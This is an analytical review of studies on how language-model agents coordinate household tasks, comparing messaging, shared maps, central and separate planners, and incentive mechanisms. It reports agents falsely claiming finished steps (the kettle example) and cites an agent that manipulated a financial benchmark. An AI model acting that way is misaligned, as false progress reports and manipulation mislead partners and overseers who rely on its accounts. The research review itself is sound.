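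Agents that duplicate each other's choices 94% of the time do better than agents that almost never do, perhaps because each can make up for the other's failures. If both agents go for the same cup, one of them will probably deliver it even if the other fails. Once they have divided the work, nobody covers for an agent that fails or wrongly reports that it has finished. With costed messages, the success rate fell by 18 points but the average share of each task done fell by only four, so teams seem to have often stopped just short of the end. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe this happening when one agent announces that a step is complete, the other confirms it, and both stop.

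The silent agents also had time to explore. By the end of a task, 92% of the things seen by at least one agent had been seen by both, so they had little private information left to share. With a much tighter time limit, searching the house separately would probably be a worse strategy.

### What the agents talked about

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared two kinds of overlap to find out whether messages gave the agents a common picture of the house. *Observation convergence* is the number of things both agents have seen, divided by the number that at least one has seen. *Belief convergence* is the same calculation after adding everything each agent has heard about from its partner. Belief convergence minus observation convergence is supposed to show how much talking contributed.

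Suppose the robot has seen a cabinet, a cup and a counter, and the humanoid has seen a bed, a lamp and the same counter. They share one of five objects, an overlap of 0.20. If the robot mentions the cup, they share two of five and the overlap rises to 0.40. If the robot instead mentions a vase that neither has seen, the humanoid adds it to its list but the robot does not. They then share one of six, and the overlap falls to 0.17.

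With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, costed messages lowered the overlap between the agents' beliefs by 0.15, and free messages lowered it by 0.05. If the messages had not mentioned things that neither agent had seen, they would have raised the overlap by 0.19 and 0.06 respectively. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that accurate messages bring the agents' beliefs closer and that invented ones undo this benefit.

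The calculation does not fully support this conclusion. Mentioning something that at least one agent has seen can never lower the overlap, so the corrected figures could not have been negative, whatever the agents wrote. The uncorrected figures may also be too low, because the calculation never adds a sender's own claims to the sender's beliefs. For example, if the task's instructions name a vase, both agents expect to find one, but mentioning it still lowers the overlap.

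Between 60% and 69% of mentions were of things that neither agent had seen. Only 59 of 511 mentions (12%) were of things the sender had seen and the receiver hadn't when messages carried a penalty, and 31 of 375 (8%) when there was no penalty. Without the penalty, the agents also repeated nearly identical status reports.

Some of the things that agents mentioned without either having seen them were real. In one successful task, the agents had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. The robot's two printed progress reports contain seven mentions, three of which the software classified as things neither agent had seen. The pair still completed the whole task, while silent agents had completed a third of it.

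Other messages were false. In a task with free messages, the agents had to gather a kettle, a lamp and a backpack in the entryway and then move everything to the dining room. The robot first reported that it had moved the kettle, and the humanoid, which had reported that it couldn't find one, accepted this. When the robot admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, the humanoid insisted that this step was complete. They agreed to skip the lamp and the backpack, and the humanoid then said it was placing the kettle on a dining chair. They completed none of the task, whereas silent agents completed 83% of it.

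### A leader and a follower

A speaker who knows where everything is can also give bad directions. Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, had a Leader guide a Follower to an object, such as an apple, in a simulated room. The Leader could see the position of every object, while the Follower could see only objects within two metres and in front of it. In 100 tasks, the Leader reached the target 35 times and the Follower 17 times. A single agent with the Follower's limited view succeeded in 11 tasks, and one with full vision in 16.

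In a typical failure, the Leader said the apple was to the Follower's left and told it to move left. The direction was correct from where the Leader stood, but the Follower walked into a wall. Baek and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge, the tendency of someone who knows something to forget that others don't.

The Leader, however, had access to the Follower's view, because one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both parts in a single context containing both agents' observations. It was instructed not to let the Follower use the Leader's observations. When the model wrote "move left", the description of the wall was therefore in its prompt. The set-up is closer to an omniscient simulation than to two robots with private information, and it shows that a model can fail to account for a partner's situation even when it has a full description of it.

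Baek and colleagues recommend that followers ask more questions, because the Follower asked an average of 2.0 in successful tasks and 1.0 in failed ones. But they don't report a separate success rate for a Follower that couldn't ask, and a Follower may find it easier to ask a sensible question when it is already near a recognisable landmark. The benefit of having a Leader is also uncertain, because it amounts to six tasks. When the researchers reran failed tasks with a longer time limit, six of the limited-view agent's seven new successes came within the original limit, so chance alone can evidently change that many results.

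### Every combination of seeing, sharing and predicting

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, removed conversation altogether. They gave 1,000 PARTNR tasks to a robot and a simulated human that could send no messages, and made each agent's graph depend only on its own view. In the original version, they write, the robot also had access to what the human perceived. Three additions could each be on or off:

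- **Seeing the partner.** When the agents are in the same room, each receives a short description of what the other is doing, such as "Picking apple_0". Each also receives whatever is in the other's view at that moment.
- **Exchanging object knowledge.** When the agents are in the same room, software copies the current position and condition of every object that either knows about into both graphs. It doesn't record which agent supplied the information.
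- **Predicting.** Before choosing its own action, each planner writes down what it expects its partner to do next.

The researchers ran all eight combinations with four models. They measured success, the number of simulator steps, and extraneous effort, the ratio of unnecessary object rearrangements to total actions. The table gives extraneous effort and steps for the runs without prediction.

| Addition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
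|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3%, 4,214 | 39.4%, 3,056 | 44.3%, 4,118 | 38.2%, 3,857 |
| Seeing | 58.5%, 4,022 | 36.5%, 3,425 | 33.0%, 3,193 | 28.1%, 3,112 |
| Exchanging | 69.6%, 4,914 | 43.0%, 3,041 | 38.2%, 3,081 | 34.8%, 2,951 |
| Both | 58.5%, 3,781 | 36.5%, 3,095 | 33.3%, 2,911 | 27.5%, 2,794 |

Seeing the partner reduced extraneous effort for all four models, because an agent that sees its partner pick up an apple has no reason to fetch it. Exchanging knowledge about objects saved Gemini 25% of its steps and DeepSeek 23%, because agents didn't have to search rooms their partner had already searched. For these two models, seeing the partner saved almost as many steps, and combining the two was only slightly better than either alone.

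With seeing, exchanging or both, the agents wasted less time but completed about as many tasks as before. For the three stronger models, the success rate changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, which is about what chance would produce with one run of each combination.

Seeing and exchanging saved time mostly by shortening the end of the task, without changing how the agents divided the work. The robot completed between 52% and 61% of the subtasks, but it usually finished first, and the human carried on alone. Jobs that only the human can do, such as washing and filling, often have to wait until somebody brings the object to the right place. A robot could therefore score well on subtasks completed and still leave its partner to finish the job alone.

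Both additions work only when the agents are in the same room. Otherwise, each agent learns only that its partner is "Acting in another room". Both additions also come from the simulator's own records, so they contain no errors. A real robot would have to recognise from its camera that its partner is picking up an apple, and it would sometimes be wrong.

### Why predictions made things worse

Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and available information. The table shows the change in percentage points.

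| Information available | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | −5.9 | −3.1 | −4.4 | −7.1 |
| Exchanging | +1.9 | −4.8 | −4.1 | −6.6 |
| Seeing | −2.2 | −3.7 | −2.1 | −5.2 |
| Both | −5.1 | −4.7 | −2.5 | −2.4 |

Some of these changes could be chance on their own. But if prediction made no difference and the 16 results were independent, so lopsided a split would occur about once in 2,000 experiments. (The results are not fully independent, because they come from the same tasks and models.)

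Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that agents rely on their predictions too soon. If the robot predicts that the human will put away the plate, it may leave the plate alone, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody puts it away. Consistent with this, prediction reduced extraneous effort in 11 of the 16 combinations, so the agents were mostly not colliding more often.

Their predictions of the human's actions were also poor. The best model named the type of action correctly about 55% of the time under a lenient score, which also accepts what the human is already doing. For example, if the human is carrying a cup to a table and will next put it down, this score accepts the prediction that the human will walk to the table. When only the next action counted, the model's best result was 35%.

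DeepSeek's results fit the explanation well. As the model received more information, its robot's lenient score rose from 28% to 49%, and the harm from predicting shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. The Llama models did not show this pattern.

The experiment's design may have contributed to the harm. Each response could be at most 250 tokens, so a planner that had to write about its partner had fewer tokens left to reason about its own move. The prediction prompt was also longer, because it described the partner's possible actions. A fairer test would have the agents write an equally long prediction about something irrelevant, such as the weather, or make the prediction in a separate call to the model.

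### Objects from nowhere

Exchanging object knowledge lowered the success rate of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 60.9% to 54.3%, and the model took 700 more steps. The exchange was instant and free of errors, so neither delays nor false reports could have caused the decline.

Szlatincsán and colleagues propose that the model couldn't infer why its graph had changed. Suppose the task is to put a cup and a plate on the dining table, and the human has just moved the cup from the bedroom to the kitchen on the way there. When the agents meet, the cup's position changes in the robot's graph. If the robot could see what the human was doing, it could infer that the human was already moving the cup. Without that information, the robot treats the cup as another misplaced object, and both agents may try to move it.

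Two results support this explanation. When the 8B model could also see its partner, the exchange no longer did harm, and the model reached its highest success rate, 62.3%. Prediction raised the model's success rate only when it had the exchange but couldn't see its partner, and that rise of 1.9 points could be chance. Having to write about its partner may have led the model to account for who was handling the object.

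A small model may simply make more mistakes when given a longer list of objects. Szlatincsán and colleagues didn't test their own explanation directly, but it would be easy to do so by having the software add a label such as "moved by the human 40 steps ago" to each item it copies. If their explanation is right, the label should remove most of the harm even when the agents can't see each other, but if the length of the list is the problem, the label would add to it and might do more harm.

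### Two robots with perfect maps

As a control, the researchers gave both Llama models a complete, continuously updated map of the house. With no additions, tasks took 43% fewer steps than with private maps, because the agents didn't have to search for anything. The 70B model completed 76.9% of tasks, compared with 77.5% in its best run with private maps. The 8B model improved slightly, from 62.3% to 64.7%.

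Most of the extraneous effort, or unnecessary work, remained even with perfect maps. In the best run with perfect maps, it was 54.8% for the 8B model and 31.5% for the 70B model, compared with 58.5% and 36.5% in the best runs with private maps. A perfect map doesn't show the partner's intentions. Seeing the partner still lowered extraneous effort by about five percentage points for the 8B model and four for the 70B model.

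The results of Szlatincsán and colleagues don't quite establish their conclusion that most redundant work is a failure of coordination, because they didn't run either model alone. A robot that misunderstands its instructions would move things unnecessarily even with no partner in the house, and that would count as extraneous effort. The control does show that sharing observations, as supporters of pooling propose, would remove little of this waste if the agents still planned separately.

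Predicting a partner's next action lowered success even when the agents had perfect maps of the house, though by at most 1.6 points for the 70B model. The agents still named the type of action correctly less than half the time. They knew everything about the house, so the only thing left uncertain was how another copy of the same model would decide.

### The channel, the content or the model

Talking might fail because of the channel, for example if messages take too long or interrupt the partner. It might also fail because the messages are false or irrelevant, or because the models make poor use of even accurate, relevant ones.

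Making messages free didn't restore success in Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's experiment, so the cost of messages is unlikely to be the main reason for the failures. But each message that arrived also made the partner plan again, so free messages may have led to more interruptions.

There is stronger evidence that the content of the messages was at fault. False reports led the agents with the kettle to abandon steps that silent agents completed. When software exchanged accurate object positions in Szlatincsán and colleagues' experiment, the stronger models did not succeed less often, and two of them needed about a quarter fewer steps. However, the two experiments used different models, and the exchange included no promises or progress reports, which did the most damage in the kettle task.

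The choice of model surely matters too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large all date from 2024, and newer models may not make errors such as claiming to have moved a kettle they never found. Among Szlatincsán and colleagues' models, the same accurate information helped Gemini and harmed Llama 8B. A newer model won't necessarily do better at everything, though. DeepSeek completed the most tasks of the four models, but with no additions its robot was the worst at predicting its partner.

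To separate the causes, researchers could run the same household tasks with five kinds of communication:

| Version | What passes between the agents |
|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing |
| Free text | Whatever the model writes |
| Checked text | The same, after software removes objects the sender has not recorded and actions it has not carried out |
| Labelled facts | Object positions, with who reported them and when |
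| Unlabelled facts | The same positions without the labels |

Researchers should run every version with an older model and a current one. If the current model does better with free text than in silence while the older one does worse, the older model's limitations caused the problem. If checked text restores the older model's success, the content of the messages caused it. If even checked text does worse than silence, the likely causes are interruptions or the loss of duplicated work that had guarded against failures. The last two versions would test whether labels prevent the harm that Szlatincsán and colleagues found.

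About 1,000 tasks per version would usually be enough to detect a fall in success from 80% to 75%, and PARTNR's validation set has that many. The researchers should also vary how much the agents can find out for themselves. Silent agents did well when both had time to see nearly everything in the house. If each robot could reach only one floor and neither could talk, the one downstairs would never learn that the cup it was looking for was in an upstairs bedroom, even if it watched its partner whenever they met on the stairs.

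## Whether one controller outperforms separate planners

Two robots with the same perfect map still duplicate work when each plans alone. A single planner for both can avoid this. In theory, such a planner can always do at least as well as separate ones, but the proof assumes perfect planning. Supporters of pooling information under one planner expect the advantage to hold when that planner is a language model, while supporters of separate planners expect one model to lose track of a large team and give orders based on old reports.

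### Four ways to run a household

Chang and colleagues compared several arrangements on the PARTNR household tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did the planning in all four arrangements below, and the simulator carried out grasping and walking without errors. The planners always had the layout of the house, but in three of the four arrangements the agents had to search for the objects.

| Planning | Locations of objects | Steps | Success |
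|---|---|---|---|
| One planner for two agents | Known | 1,347 | 74% |
| One planner for two agents | Unknown | 2,298 | 74% |
| A planner for each of two agents | Unknown | 3,295 | 73% |
| One agent alone | Unknown | 2,519 | 73% |

Having to search added 951 steps (71%) to the central planner's total. Dividing the decisions between two planners added another 997 steps (43%). Compared with one agent working alone, two agents took 31% more steps with separate planners and 9% fewer with a central planner.

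The central planner saved time but completed no more tasks. All the planners used the same model, and Chang and colleagues found that they skipped steps, undid finished ones and put objects on the wrong furniture. Other changes affected success much more than central planning did. When the separate planners had to rely on learned movement skills, which sometimes fail, their success rate fell from 73% to 57%. It fell to 30% when they also had to build their world graph from camera images. Movement skills and perception may therefore matter more to a real robot's success than whether one planner controls the team.

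A second agent can speed up a task even when the two plan separately. When people controlled the simulated agents, pairs took 2,370 steps on average and individuals took 3,047. A person working with a robot run by Llama 3.1 70B took 4,268. Since two people also make separate decisions, much of the language-model teams' slowness must come from how badly each planner anticipates and responds to its partner.

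### What the 997 steps measure

Unlike the separate planners, the central planner has complete information about both agents and chooses both actions. Chang and colleagues gave it both advantages at once, so their comparison can't show how much each contributed to the 997 steps.

Private observations probably contributed little, because the robot in the original PARTNR had access to what the human perceived, according to Szlatincsán and colleagues. Private intentions are a more likely cause. Extraneous effort was four times as high with two separate planners as with one agent alone, which fits this explanation.

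Chang and colleagues did not test a pair of separate planners that both know where everything is. Szlatincsán and colleagues did, in their own household setup, and perfect maps reduced the number of steps by 43%. The same reduction would bring Chang and colleagues' separate planners down from 3,295 steps to about 1,880, compared with 1,347 for the central planner. On this estimate, planning separately adds about 40% to the number of steps whether or not the agents have to search. The estimate is rough because the two studies gave their agents different records.

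### Orders, discussion and mixtures of the two

An older experiment removed private information almost entirely. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, gave every planner full knowledge of the environment and of each robot's abilities. They compared four arrangements:

- **Central:** one model chooses every robot's next action.
- **Separate:** each robot has its own model, and the models take turns to speak until one of them announces a plan for all.
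- **Discussion with a first draft:** a central model proposes a plan, which the robots' models then discuss.
- **Central with objections:** a central model proposes a plan, each robot's model checks its own part, and the central model revises the plan until nobody objects.

The tasks came from simulated warehouses with 4 to 32 robots. In one task, each robot arm could move coloured boxes only within its own cell or into a neighbouring one. Central planning with objections succeeded most often and took the fewest steps, while separate planning succeeded least often and used the most text. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) gives success rates on the coloured-box task of 82.5% for central planning with objections and 25% for separate planning.

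Separate planners often repeated one another or kept proposing the same action. A run also counted as a failure if the discussion became too long for the model or didn't reach agreement in time, so a low score doesn't always mean the robots did something wrong. With few robots, the purely central planner did about as well as the one that received objections, but it fell behind as teams grew. In the hardest warehouse it was worse at every team size, partly because nobody checked its plans for collisions.

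The robots' models had no facts that the central model lacked. Their objections helped because the models rechecked the plan one robot at a time. Nayak and colleagues' LLaMAR benefited similarly from extra model calls that checked and corrected its plans.

Later papers have simplified this result. *COHERENT* (2024) and *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) both cite it as evidence that central communication beats dialogue. Central communication did beat dialogue when each was used alone, but the best arrangement combined them.

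Chen, Arkin and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now very old. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on household tasks for two to four agents. Combining the agents' information in one place was still crucial, and simple messages closed only part of the gap between separate and central planning. Removing the camera images did little harm, so the models' main difficulty was planning for a team rather than recognising objects.

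*CoCoBench* also scores how well agents coordinate, whether or not they finish. In tasks where they share a tool, such as a single knife, the score is

$$C = \left(1 - \frac{c}{a}\right)\min\left(1, \frac{M^*}{L}\right),$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts to use the tool, $c$ is the number of collisions over it, $L$ is the number of steps taken and $M^*$ is the number in a reference solution. Suppose two robots reach for the knife ten times, collide twice, and take 24 steps where the reference takes 18. They score 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, even if every vegetable ends up sliced. A success rate would hide the collisions, which could be dangerous with a real knife.

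### An elected leader against a central planner

Separate planners did better than a central system, COHERENT, in a test by Yu, Xie and colleagues (*DynaHMRC*, 2026). In COHERENT, one model receives all the robots' observations and the full history at every time step and writes a command for each robot.

DynaHMRC gives each robot its own model and works in five stages:

1. Each robot describes its abilities to the others.
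2. Each proposes a division of labour and makes a case for becoming the leader.
3. The robots vote. If repeated votes end in a tie, another model picks the leader.
4. Each robot chooses its own actions, using what it observes, its recent memory, messages from the others and the leader's plan.
5. At fixed intervals the robots discuss their progress, and the leader updates the plan.

The robots had to pack objects into a tray, sort coloured solids or make a sandwich. The largest team had a fixed arm, an arm on wheels, a wheeled robot without an arm, and a drone. COHERENT and DynaHMRC both used GPT-4o. Each cell in the table gives COHERENT's success rate first and DynaHMRC's second.

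| During the task | Two types of robot | Three types | Four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 65% / 80% | 53% / 80% | 56% / 86% |
| The goal changes | 61% / 86% | 36% / 74% | 56% / 90% |
| An area becomes off limits | not tested | 62% / 78% | 74% / 92% |

DynaHMRC also did better than COHERENT in seven of eight comparisons in which a robot joined or left the team. The exception was a team that lost its drone and kept its other three robots, where COHERENT succeeded 52% of the time and DynaHMRC 41%. COHERENT's percentages are consistent with 54, 81 and 27 runs for teams with two, three and four types of robot, so the figures for teams with four types are the least certain.

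COHERENT's model had more information than any of DynaHMRC's and still did worse. Yu and colleagues think this is mainly because models struggle to attend to everything in a long prompt, and because details in a central record get lost or go out of date. COHERENT's prompts and answers came to about 7,000 tokens per call, roughly twice as many as DynaHMRC's robots used to choose an action. But GPT-4o can handle far longer prompts, and COHERENT's success rate didn't fall steadily as the team grew, and even rose with team size when an area was off limits.

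DynaHMRC also used more computation. When nothing changed during the task, it used about 206,000 tokens per run, compared with 117,000 for COHERENT. The central planner might also have done better with 75% more tokens, for example by checking each plan before sending it.

DynaHMRC is not purely decentralised either, because it has a leader. Yu and colleagues tested a version without one, using a small Qwen3 model they had trained for these tasks. Success fell from 85% to 72% when nothing changed, and from 80% to 60% when the goal changed. The leader gives no direct orders, but the shared plan evidently helps.

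CoELA, which has separate planners and no leader, is a closer test of full separation. Yu and colleagues compared it with COHERENT on the packing task, with a robot joining or leaving at one of three moments. When a robot joined, CoELA did better at all three moments. When a robot left, it was slightly ahead at one and behind at the other two, in one case scoring 22% against COHERENT's 50%. On this evidence, separate planning alone has no clear advantage over COHERENT.

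### One wrong list

Yu and colleagues also describe how a mistake by COHERENT's central planner delayed a team. A fixed arm called Bob, a mobile arm called Alice and a drone called Lucy had to put a book, a fork and a bar of soap into a tray. By step 9, the tray contained the book and some toothpaste, and the central planner counted the toothpaste as progress.

Once the soap was in the tray, the planner's list contained three objects. From step 19 to step 26, the planner repeatedly declared the job finished or told the robots to wait, although the fork was still missing. At step 27 it told Bob to pick up the fork, but Bob reported no fork in its own record of the scene. Alice and Lucy then searched elsewhere until the time limit at step 30. The team scored one third although two of the three objects were in place, perhaps because of a deduction for the toothpaste.

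Yu and colleagues call the central record a single point of failure. With separate planners, Alice might have noticed that nobody had delivered the fork and kept looking. But separate planners can also spread a false belief by talking, as the robot and humanoid did when they agreed that a missing kettle was already in place. A few lines of code comparing the tray with the list of targets would have caught the toothpaste error with either one controller or separate planners.

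### Five arrangements on an equal budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared arrangements under much tighter controls in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave each team the same total reasoning budget as a single agent. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, covering 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Average success | Error factor |
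|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a program joins their results | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns subtasks and checks the results | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, with some direct talk between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The error factor estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. A factor of 17.2 therefore doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, centralised teams failed 53.7% of tasks and single agents 53.4%.

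The ranking of the factors is still informative. Independent agents have nobody to catch a mistake before it reaches the final result. Debate lets the other agents object, and an orchestrator checks each piece of work before combining them. Centralised teams also left out needed information less often than the other arrangements. But the error factor did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues controlled for other differences between the arrangements.

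The kind of task mattered far more than the average suggests. The next table gives the change in success relative to a single agent.

| Task | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Office work | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Web research | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Fixing software | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | −50% | −42% | −70% |

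Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read news about a merger while another reads company filings, and the orchestrator combines what they find. Crafting a wall in Minecraft is harder to divide because it takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, move the stone and craft. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though a single agent could already see both. Exchanging messages used up reasoning capacity that a single agent could have spent on the task.

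Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose their advantage when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. PARTNR's results fit this pattern, since its single agent succeeded 73% of the time and adding a second agent didn't raise that figure. The match may be a coincidence, because Kim and colleagues tested computer tasks rather than robots. On a computer, one agent can switch instantly from a filing to a news page. A robot can only be in one room at a time, so a second robot can save time even when a second planner doesn't help.

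The orchestrator in the "centralised" arrangement leaves the details to the other agents, unlike a central controller that chooses every action. The single agent is closer to such a controller because it has all the information and makes every decision. On average, it did about as well as the group of debating agents, but took 7 turns instead of 26.

### Conditions that favour each side

A central controller helps most when one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that language-model teams managed handovers more easily than actions that had to happen in the same time step. In a handover, a robot can leave a cup on the counter for its partner to collect a minute later. Two robots moving a wardrobe must lift at the same time, and a single planner can order both to do so. If each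 robot has its own room to tidy, joint planning adds little after they have divided the rooms.

Communication delay reduces the controller's advantage. Chang and colleagues' central planner made about 21 decisions per task and finished 997 steps sooner than the separate planners. If both agents had to stand still while reports and orders travelled, a delay of 48 steps per decision would erase that lead. A shorter delay could be enough if the agents also lost steps on errands based on old reports.

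More agents make both arrangements harder to run. A central prompt grows with the number of robots, $n$. In a discussion where each robot reads everything said before its turn, the robots together read $n(n-1)/2$ messages per round, or 6 for four robots and 496 for 32. Central planning therefore needs less reading in total, but it must all fit into one prompt. Chen, Arkin and colleagues limited the prompt to 3,500 tokens, which left at most about 109 per robot in the largest teams. That limit matters less now that models can read far more, but *CoCoBench* found that performance still fell as teams grew, especially with weaker open models.

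Engineers can also limit the central controller to resolving conflicts between agents' actions. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets each robot arm choose its own action and report it to a server, along with anything the other arms must avoid or help with. The server applies fixed rules and stops any arm whose action conflicts with another's, such as when two arms reach for the same cube, but it can't propose a better plan. In simulation, this method succeeded about as often as discussion in natural language and needed less than a seventieth of the communication.

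Song and colleagues divide the planning instead. A general planner sorts the robots into groups, and a manager in each group chooses its robots' commands. Each robot's model then checks whether its command is possible. On complex assembly tasks, the system was over 40% more efficient than the best alternative they tested. Dividing the planning this way suits work that separates into fairly independent parts, because no manager has to process information about the whole team.

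Separate planners handle breakdowns better if the robots can cover for one another. Suppose a central controller fails in 5% of tasks, and so does each of four separate planners, independently. All four robots stop in 5% of tasks under the controller, but almost never with separate planners. However, at least one separate planner fails in 19% of tasks, so the central controller is safer if the job needs every robot, for example because only one can reach the top shelf. A backup controller would help if the first one crashed, but it wouldn't prevent an error like the one with the toothpaste if it copied the same list.

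### Separating information from choice

None of these experiments varies information and choice independently. A test that did would need four versions of the same household:

| | One planner chooses both actions | Each robot has its own planner |
|---|---|---|
| **Pooled information** | The planner reads both robots' records | Both planners read both records |
| **Private information** | The planner reads only what both robots know and writes conditional orders | Each planner reads only its own robot's record |

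In the version with joint choice and private information, the planner works like Nayyar and colleagues' imaginary coordinator. It might give one robot the rule "If you have found the cup, take it to the sink; otherwise, search the bedroom" and give the other a matching rule.

All four versions should use the same model and the same total number of tokens, and the robots should send no other messages. In the version with two planners and pooled records, the researchers should tell each planner in its prompt which robot it controls, or the two copies of the model may keep choosing the same job. They should also run one robot alone to find out whether the second robot helps.

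The top row would show how many steps separate choice adds when nobody lacks information, and the bottom row how many it adds when observations are private. If the two increases are equal, private observations and separate choices do independent harm. If the increase is larger in the bottom row, private observations make it harder for separate planners to anticipate each other. With margins of error like Chang and colleagues', about 1,000 tasks per version would usually be enough to detect a 400-step difference between the two increases.

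Conditional orders are of the most practical interest because, if they work nearly as well as pooling, a household could have one planner without letting it read every robot's records. They would probably do worse where the useful facts are hard to foresee, such as when a robot with a rule about cups finds the bedroom flooded.

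## What private information does when interests conflict

All the planners in those household tests shared one goal, so a controller had no reason to suspect that a report about a cup was false. Agents that work for different owners may gain by lying. A centrally controlled system then needs to give agents a reason to report truthfully, as well as a channel for their reports.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists information asymmetry among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. An agent that bargains without knowing the other side's limit risks a refusal when it asks for more. Sometimes both sides ask for too much and miss a deal that would have suited them both. Hammond and colleagues attribute this to the agents' incentives rather than a lack of skill, so they doubt that general progress in AI will solve it. They expect that, as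 agents improve, reasons to hide information will become a bigger obstacle than limits on communication. Agents can also mislead one another. In one experiment the paper describes, a trading agent that learned to maximise its profit manipulated a financial benchmark that other traders relied on.

### Why a controller can't simply ask

Suppose Alice has booked a household's only robot for the evening, and Bob wants it. Giving up the booking would cost Alice the equivalent of $c$ credits, and having it is worth $v$ credits to Bob. The two figures are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only Alice's assistant knows $c$, and only Bob's knows $v$. A controller asks both assistants for their figures. If Bob's is higher, it gives him the booking and has him pay Alice the average of the two.

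If both assistants are honest, every worthwhile swap takes place. But if Bob's true value is 0.8, his assistant does better by reporting about 0.53. Bob then misses some swaps but pays less for the others, and his expected gain rises from 0.16 to 0.21. Alice's assistant has the same reason to exaggerate her cost. The two can settle on rules where Bob's assistant reports $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$, Alice's reports $\tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$, and neither gains by changing its rule alone. If Bob's value is 0.5 and Alice's cost is 0.3, the assistants report 0.42 and 0.45, so the controller leaves the booking with Alice, although a swap would have produced a gain of 0.2.

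In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' reports into decisions and payments. It is incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting truthfully when the others do. Hao and colleagues combine this with budget balance, meaning that payments between agents cancel out on average, so no outsider has to contribute.

The controller could remove the incentive to lie by doing the exaggerating itself. It would ask for the true figures, swap only if $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/4, and set the price at $(v+c)/3 + 1/6$. The exaggerated reports would have produced the same swaps and prices, so neither assistant can gain by lying. The same method works for any set of rules, a result known as the revelation principle. Haggling in English therefore can't do better than the best truthful mechanism, as long as both agents pursue their owners' interests skilfully.

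### The limit on voluntary trade

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that even the best truthful mechanism must miss some worthwhile trades. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single item, under these conditions:

- Each privately knows what the item is worth to them, and cares only about the expected gain.
- The two valuations are independent and can fall anywhere in their ranges, and the ranges overlap, so that a trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
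- Each does best by reporting truthfully.
- Each takes part voluntarily, which means that neither expects to lose once they know their own valuation.
- Nobody outside adds money.

For Alice and Bob, the size of the loss is easy to calculate. The gain from a swap is $d = v - c$, and positive values of $d$ have probability density $1 - d$. If everyone knew both figures, the expected gain would be

$$\int_0^1 d(1-d)\,dd = \frac{1}{6}.$$

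The best mechanism that meets the conditions swaps only when $d$ is at least 1/4, which gives

$$\int_{1/4}^1 d(1-d)\,dd = \frac{9}{64},$$

or about 84% of the maximum. It misses 44% of the worthwhile swaps, but those are the ones with the least to gain.

A central authority can recover the other 16% if it has the power to drop one of the conditions. With its own money, it could make every worthwhile swap, charging Bob only Alice's cost and paying Alice Bob's full value. Neither assistant's report would then affect the price its own side faces, so both could safely be honest. But the authority would have to add $v - c$ each time. On average this subsidy is 1/6, which equals the entire gain from the swaps.

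An authority that can compel people to take part needs no subsidy. It can have each side pay or receive the average effect of its report on the other side, with a fixed adjustment that treats the two equally. Each side again does best by reporting honestly, and every worthwhile swap takes place. If Bob's value is $v$, his expected gain is $v^2/2 - 1/12$, which is negative when $v$ is below about 0.41. Alice expects to lose if her cost is above about 0.59. On any given evening, roughly two in five owners on each side would rather opt out.

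They might still agree to the scheme when they move in, before they know how badly they'll want the robot on a particular evening, because each would expect to gain about 0.083 per evening under compulsion and 0.070 under the best voluntary mechanism. The authority would later hold them to the agreement. A controller that only collects reports, with neither money nor the power to bind anyone, can't achieve more than 84% of the gain possible under compulsion.

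### Disclosure with strings attached

Some facts can be proved, which makes lying about them pointless. The seller of the best used car on a lot will show an inspector's report. Buyers then think less of sellers who show nothing, so the seller of the next-best car shows a report too, and so on until only the worst car has none. Economists call this unravelling, and where it works, nobody needs to force disclosure.

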